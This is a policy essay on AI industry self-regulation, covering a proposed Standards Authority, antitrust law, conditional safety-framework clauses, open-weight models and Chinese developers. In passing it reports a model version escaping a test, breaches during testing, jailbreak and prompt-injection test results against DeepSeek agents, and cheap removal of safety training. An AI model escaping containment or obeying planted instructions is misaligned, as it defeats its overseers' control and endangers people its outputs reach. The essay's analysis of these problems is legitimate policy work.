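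The SEC's role also matters legally because the US Constitution limits Congress's ability to give government power to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes law professor Kevin Frazier's paper on whether an AI version of FINRA would survive a similar challenge. A purely voluntary Authority would avoid the problem only because it would have no government power.

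Congress has authorized self-regulatory bodies for futures trading, horse racing and the electricity grid. Fortune (2026) therefore overstates the obstacle when it reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The grid is the most encouraging precedent. Utilities set up a reliability council in 1968 with voluntary standards. After a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in 2003, Congress made such standards compulsory under a federal regulator. The Authority could also begin with voluntary standards that Congress later makes compulsory, ideally without waiting for a disaster.

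### What went wrong in 1996

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), also had a federal supervisor and power over its members. It ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who quoted prices there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again lost at least $250 to the gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth of a dollar.

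The SEC concluded in August 1996 that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that market makers had unduly influenced how it regulated them. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including independent public representation in its governance and an internal audit function outside the industry's control. NASD separated its regulatory work from the market, and in 2006 gave up its ownership of Nasdaq.

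Outsiders could catch the dealers because the dealers' price quotes were public. Developers' test results are often confidential, so a similar failure by an AI standards body might go unnoticed for longer. This is a good reason to require the Authority to publish as much as it safely can.

FINRA now wants to undo part of the 1996 settlement. In November 2026 it asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. Public governors would then hold 41.7% to 47.4% of the seats, excluding the chief executive's. FINRA argues that it no longer owns Nasdaq, that professional staff control its enforcement decisions, and that the SEC still supervises it. Those are fair points, but from what is known so far, none would apply to the Authority, because its founders make the products it would judge and it would have no supervisor.

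| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, then a condition of selling frontier models in the US | Three founders; no known duty to join |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not specified |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
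| Board | Public majority, which FINRA wants to end | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not known |
| Funding | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not known |
| Checks on members | Inspections | Tests of each frontier model | Standards for tests; certified auditors |

### What rivals may lawfully agree

A body run by competitors also has to stay within competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. Companies that lose a private case pay three times the damage they caused.

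Safety is a weaker defence under antitrust law than one might expect. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that companies cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is bad. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar claim.

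The law is friendlier to product standards, as long as companies don't use them to shut out rivals. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to attend a standards meeting and vote against allowing plastic conduit in buildings. They won 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the leading steel producer was not immune from liability, since it had packed the meeting instead of relying on honest arguments that plastic was a fire hazard.

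European law can also punish companies for agreeing to hold back a safer or cleaner technology, even though it lets their engineers discuss many technical questions together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement.

For AI developers, the likely treatment in the United States is roughly as follows.

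| What developers do together | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about attacks and security flaws | Low | The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of this kind should not be a problem |
| Agree on how to describe a safety test | Low | It helps customers to compare models |
| Set a minimum safety test for members | Moderate | The test might exclude rivals without good reason |
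| Share training plans or release dates | High | Rivals could use them to compete less |
| Refuse to supply developers without a certificate | High | It could be an unlawful boycott |
| Agree to delay a model or cap its abilities | Very high | It limits what customers can buy |

A developer may always decide on its own to slow down, but promising to slow down if others do is legally risky. Such conditional promises make cooperation rational in the repeated game, but to a competition lawyer they can look like an offer to form a cartel. Within days of the September calls for a slowdown, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). Rivals' public statements that they agree with one another don't by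 themselves prove an agreement to act, so the plaintiffs will probably need more evidence.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, considers having a single auditor test every developer's models, which would reduce direct contact between rivals. If one model proved dangerous, all the developers would pause related work. The paper still identifies competition law as an obstacle. If each developer signs with the auditor because it knows the others are signing, a court may treat the separate contracts as one agreement.

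### Do the developers need an exemption?

Amodei thinks developers need some help from the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that they should advance capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Berkowitz (2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He also asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law. The government would only have to permit the developers' safety talks, not join them (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

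Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about the slowdown and said that his company would also admit independent evaluators. OpenAI needed no exemption for either, since it can do both on its own. The three companies also began their talks on a standards body without an exemption. So developers can do a lot under existing law, particularly if they confine themselves to methods of testing and reporting. But the common limits on models that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November are different, because developers who agreed on them privately would be capping the quality of what they sell.

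Several existing protections might help. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to sue, though the answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. A 2004 law protects standards bodies that notify the government. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of their work and limits damages to the actual harm, but it covers only bodies that are open, balanced among different interests and willing to hear appeals. It also doesn't protect the companies that take part, so the Authority's founders would gain little from it even if they opened the Authority to everyone.

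The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used it during the covid pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. The act requires officials to supervise the talks. That is more government involvement than Amodei asked for, but it is probably an advantage, because the officials could stop a conversation about safety from turning into one about prices.

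The broadest protection would come from Congress. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed the New York Stock Exchange to fix brokers' commissions, which would normally have been plainly illegal, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise those commissions. A federally supervised AI body could claim similar treatment if Congress gave its supervisor comparable power. The companies therefore lost their best route to legal protection when they lost federal oversight.

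Companies have less certainty in Europe. As Constantin points out, the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement does enough good to be lawful. They learn whether they were right only if somebody challenges it.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks in the meantime. "Ruse" is too harsh if it means the legal risk is imaginary, since the companies were sued almost at once. But they are right to be wary of a broad exemption. An exemption limited to test methods, incident reports and security flaws would protect the most useful conversations. Developers should have to request separate permission, in public, before they agree to delay a product.

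### A faster route than legislation

Supporters of a standards body argue mainly that it would be faster and more expert than government. Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, which no legislature could do. Frazier's abstract argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. If Congress passes the strongest bill before it, most of the measures will take effect only after 18 months, while the Authority's founders hope to start by early 2027.

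Many people in the industry liked the proposal in July. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers lists Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya among those who praised it. But they were praising a body that would work with the government, so their support shouldn't count as support for the Authority in its present form.

Setting standards quickly is also less useful if the Authority cannot act on test results. It could publish a test standard in a few months, and members could follow it immediately. But if a member's model failed the test and the member wanted to release it anyway, the Authority would need a penalty that the member considered worse than a delay.

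### Would the founders write rules for themselves?

Many critics think any body the developers control will serve their interests. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but disputes who should write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A slowdown might keep it ahead for longer.

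The companies' standards could be good even if they are self-interested, since INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, also served its members' interests. But because of that self-interest, outsiders should look at which standards the Authority avoids. For instance, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Developers have commercial reasons to keep this secret, but disclosing it would help the public judge how fast the technology might improve. Leaving unreleased models out of the Authority's incident standard would be an even worse sign than avoiding this disclosure, because most of the 2026 breaches happened during testing.

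Funding the body creates a related problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such a body to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It suggests that developers should pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral, non-industry money should be used to define what counts as safe. This division is sensible because the equipment is expensive, but paying for it gives developers less control over the verdict. The proposal doesn't specify who would supply the neutral money, though governments are the obvious candidates.

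### Smaller and open-weight developers

Safety rules can also protect large companies from small ones. Suppose a review costs a developer $10 million per model. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $200 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most startups would pay nothing. The burden would fall on a company that had almost caught up with the leaders, the rival they have most reason to fear. If the leaders also chose the benchmarks that define the frontier, they could decide when a rival started paying.

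The Authority could fix much of this by charging developers according to their revenue and letting people with no stake in the result set the threshold. If every frontier developer faced the same 30-day review, the delay would harm competition less than it seems, because their models would still reach the market in the same order.

Open-weight developers have a complaint that is harder to answer. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the standards body to fix critical flaws found after release, but open-weight developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A standard that required every developer to be able to withdraw or repair a released model would in effect ban open weights at the frontier. Such a ban might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. But the developers of closed models would profit from it, so they shouldn't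 decide whether to impose it.

Palihapitiya, who had praised Hassabis's plan, accused Amodei in September of making the case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made a similar charge about an earlier Amodei essay on testing, arguing that his fears were convenient for his company. These critics are right that Anthropic might benefit, but they don't show that the danger isn't real. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, adds that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

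### A substitute for law, or a first draft of one?

Some critics worry that legislators will treat the Authority as a reason to do nothing. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all prefer one American system to rules that vary by state. They could cite a private body's impressive standards as an argument against stricter state laws, even if those standards were not binding.

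Anthropic's record, at least, is better than this suspicion implies. On the day of Amodei's September essay, the company's policy chief called for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development in general. All three companies also reportedly wanted federal oversight of the Authority before the White House plan stalled, which companies would not normally want if their only aim were to escape regulation.

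The founders could show that they mean it by writing the Authority's rules so that a government could take them over. They could give public members a majority on its board, publish the results of its reviews, and agree in advance that a federal regulator may approve its standards and hear appeals against its decisions. They could also sign contracts that let the Authority fine them. Such contracts need careful legal advice. They would give the Authority some power over its founders before Congress acts, but none over developers that refused to sign.

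## What happens when some developers stay out or follow weaker rules?

One careless developer that stays out of a shared agreement can undo much of the others' work. Suppose four developers' models each refuse 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. Someone who tries each model once has about a 4% chance of getting help. If a fifth developer has an equally capable model that refuses only half of such requests, the chance rises to 52%.

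The four careful developers' safeguards are still worth keeping, though the developers might conclude otherwise. If they all relaxed until their models refused only 90% of requests, the chance would rise further, to 67%. Without the fifth developer, the same relaxation would have raised it from 4% to 34%. The careless fifth developer has therefore halved the value of the others' strictness.

Weak safety standards also spread through competition, since a developer that skips expensive monitoring can release sooner or charge less than its rivals. All three leading Western developers mention their rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks, though they draw different conclusions from it.

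### Clauses that depend on rivals

| Developer | Current framework | If rivals do less | Limits on relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025; under revision since August 2026 | It may lower its safeguards | Four conditions, including staying more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | It need not meet its own recommendations for the industry | It still has to follow its separate company plans |
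| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | No explicit permission to relax | None stated |

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer. It is unclear whether the clause will remain after the current rewrite.

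Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a promise to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. That slightly overstates the promise, because a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, loosened the promise much further. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Four smaller revisions followed, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

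Anthropic's policy still includes some promises about competitors, mainly for models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, but since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause anyway.

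The promise to match careful competitors requires evidence about all of them, so a single secretive developer can stop it from applying, even if that developer is safe. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Developers therefore have a good reason to want disclosure from rivals whose standards they dislike.

Google's wording is the mildest. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" when it published version 2.0 of its framework. In that version, Google also warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The September 2025 and April 2026 versions omit this warning from the corresponding passage. Google now notes only that some protections would reduce the risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A company could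 use that sentence to justify weaker protections or to persuade other companies to strengthen theirs.

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

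Critics reply that people had relied on the unconditional version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the rewrite broke promises that had influenced many people's important decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that OpenAI's document "isn't much of a commitment" in any case. A promise that lapses when rivals misbehave also fails when the public most needs a developer to keep it.

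Anthropic is probably right that a long pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on. But the example of the five developers shows that this is a poor argument for relaxing safeguards a company can keep even if its rivals don't, such as filters against weapons requests. Anthropic mostly respects this distinction, since it has kept its filters among the plans that don't depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction and relies on its four conditions instead.

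### How safeguards can decline by accident

Several conditional clauses together can lower everyone's safeguards even if no company wants that. As a simplified example, suppose developers A, B and C each block 90% of dangerous requests, and each may relax its safeguards as long as it stays one percentage point above its weakest rival. Each sees only part of what the others do, so it underestimates their safeguards by five points.

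Company A thinks B and C block 85%, so it lowers its own rate to 86%. B then estimates that A blocks 81% and lowers its rate to 82%, and C drops to 78% for the same reason. After three adjustments each, they block 62%, 58% and 54%, though none of them ever believed it was the least careful.

If each company could judge the others' safeguards to within one point, none of them would have lowered its own. Better disclosure would therefore stop this kind of decline, but it would not help against a developer that really is lax. If a fourth company blocked only 50%, the rule would let all three drop to 51%, even with perfect information.

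OpenAI's conditions, particularly the duty to announce each adjustment, would slow such a decline. The condition about overall risk is weaker, because a company could judge each step harmless and still end up with standards far below those it started with.

There is little sign that developers have used these clauses to remove safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI made its expensive new monitoring compulsory. Constantin reports that the system checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up. So far, the fear of lax rivals has most clearly affected developers' promises. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because of a situation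 that it says "has not yet arisen".

### Open-weight developers

A developer that lets anyone download its model can still follow most norms of disclosure. It can publish its tests, accept reports of flaws, protect staff who raise concerns, and warn any organisation its model breaks into during testing. It can also test for the worst case, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, since someone else might do the same. It published the results and concluded that even this version fell short of OpenAI's "High" threshold.

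The developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies, and it can't rely on them to refuse dangerous requests, because users can remove a model's safety training. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Some safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

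Open-weight developers can't follow a rule about monitoring use after release, but they could reasonably accept a stricter rule than others about testing before release, because they can't take back published weights. They could also offer a model through their own service for a few months and watch how people misuse it before they publish the weights.

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing a model's weights is a form of disclosure. They are partly right, because anyone can then test the model with its safeguards removed, repeat the developer's own tests and publish the results.

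But weights reveal very little about what happened during training. Nobody could have learned from a downloaded model that an earlier version had escaped from a test, or that managers had ignored a warning. Developers who publish weights are not especially open about other matters. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below average on the 2025 transparency index, though IBM, which also publishes model weights, scored very well.

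### What Chinese developers publish and test

Chinese developers publish detailed technical reports but much less about dangerous capabilities. Zhipu promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 but seems to have missed the deadline, since METR's late-2025 list of frameworks did not include one from Zhipu. DeepSeek did publish a safety assessment of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after people could first download the model. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better with an added risk control system.

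The comparison with Western companies depends on which one is chosen, since xAI got the same overall grade as DeepSeek from the Future of Life Institute and scored much lower than DeepSeek on the transparency index.

Tests of the models have shown a larger gap. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The Commerce Department introduced the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", so it was not disinterested, but others can repeat the tests because DeepSeek's weights are public.

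A Chinese team reached a less lopsided result two months earlier. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, on a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. It then tested Chinese and Western models the same way. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the team could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The two studies measured different things, but the Shanghai study shows that Chinese researchers are willing to test for many of the dangers that worry Western developers.

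Chinese companies also test for dangers that their government cares about and publish little of this testing. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to inciting subversion of the state, and their models should give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. A company could meet this standard without learning whether its model can hack into a bank's computer systems.

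### Contacts between the two sides

Western and Chinese experts have met for years, mostly in private. According to the Financial Times, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, in Geneva in 2023. Leading scientists from both sides have since signed joint statements, including one in Beijing in 2024 that proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or helps build weapons of mass destruction. These meetings have helped establish what the two sides agree on, but scientists can't make commitments on behalf of companies.

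The governments went further during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, agreeing to set up a dialogue on AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Officials had earlier discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The published statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not define an incident or require either side to report one. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)).

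Export controls are the most obvious obstacle to closer cooperation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while seeking China's cooperation on safety. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may be right about the danger, but a Chinese developer could easily read his proposal as a request to help its rival stay ahead.

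Accusations of copying have made disclosure between developers harder. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million queries and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic argued that models made this way may lack the original model's safeguards. A developer that believes its models have been copied will hesitate to describe its tests or safeguards to the companies it has accused, since the details might help them copy more.

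The two states also make conflicting demands about security flaws. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days, and have forbidden people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. A Chinese developer might still be able to warn Anthropic about a flaw in Claude, but telling OpenAI and Google about the same flaw would be risky. Western developers would worry that anything they sent to a Chinese company would reach its government before they had fixed the flaw.

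### What could move outsiders?

Members of an agreement can wait for outsiders to copy them. Amodei calls his version of this a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but some independent evidence supports it. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei did, though OpenAI's pilots have been narrower than the promise.

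Leading by example works best between companies that compete for the same researchers and customers. It has worked less well on xAI, and apparently hardly at all on Chinese developers. It also requires members to set rules that outsiders can realistically adopt. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that Meta and many open-weight developers are unlikely to fall within the planned Standards Authority's first round of assessments, and that some people in the industry fear the Authority will become a barrier to entry. Anthropic's pause in releases will be a harder test of leading by example, because a rival would give up far more by copying it than by inviting evaluators.

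Narrow agreements seem more promising for developers that reject broad ones. In May 2026 xAI, which had rejected most of the EU code a year earlier, joined Google and Microsoft in agreeing to let CAISI test early versions of their models before release (giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Even the American and Chinese governments agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Developers could sensibly start with two commitments that don't require agreement about manipulation or superintelligence: testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing its weights, and warning any organisation whose systems a model has entered.

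Large customers could demand more disclosure, but often don't. The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, days after the company released Grok 4 without a system card. Small businesses, which have far less buying power, are unlikely to ask for one either.

Cloud providers can restore some of the control that open-weight developers give up. When Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, it ran its own safety tests and switched on a content filter by default. This protects people who use Microsoft's copy, but anyone who dislikes the filter can run the model elsewhere.

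Insurers have mostly avoided AI risks instead of setting conditions for covering them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion might still encourage caution, because companies that use AI would have to pay for more of the damage themselves, but developers can't learn from it which safeguards would make their models insurable.

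Laws reach more of the developers that stay out of voluntary agreements than any other measure does. California's disclosure rules apply to xAI and Meta regardless of which agreements they have signed. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some of its paperwork, but not the most powerful ones. Governments have even changed the behaviour of a Chinese developer, DeepSeek. South Korea suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 and allowed them again about two months later, after the company revised its privacy policy. Italy's competition authority closed an investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts.

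DeepSeek made these modest changes to keep its app available in those countries. Governments have much less influence over a foreign developer that only publishes weights, because it may have no local business to lose and users can keep the copies they have already downloaded. For such developers, an agreement on testing before release may be more useful than any penalty afterwards.
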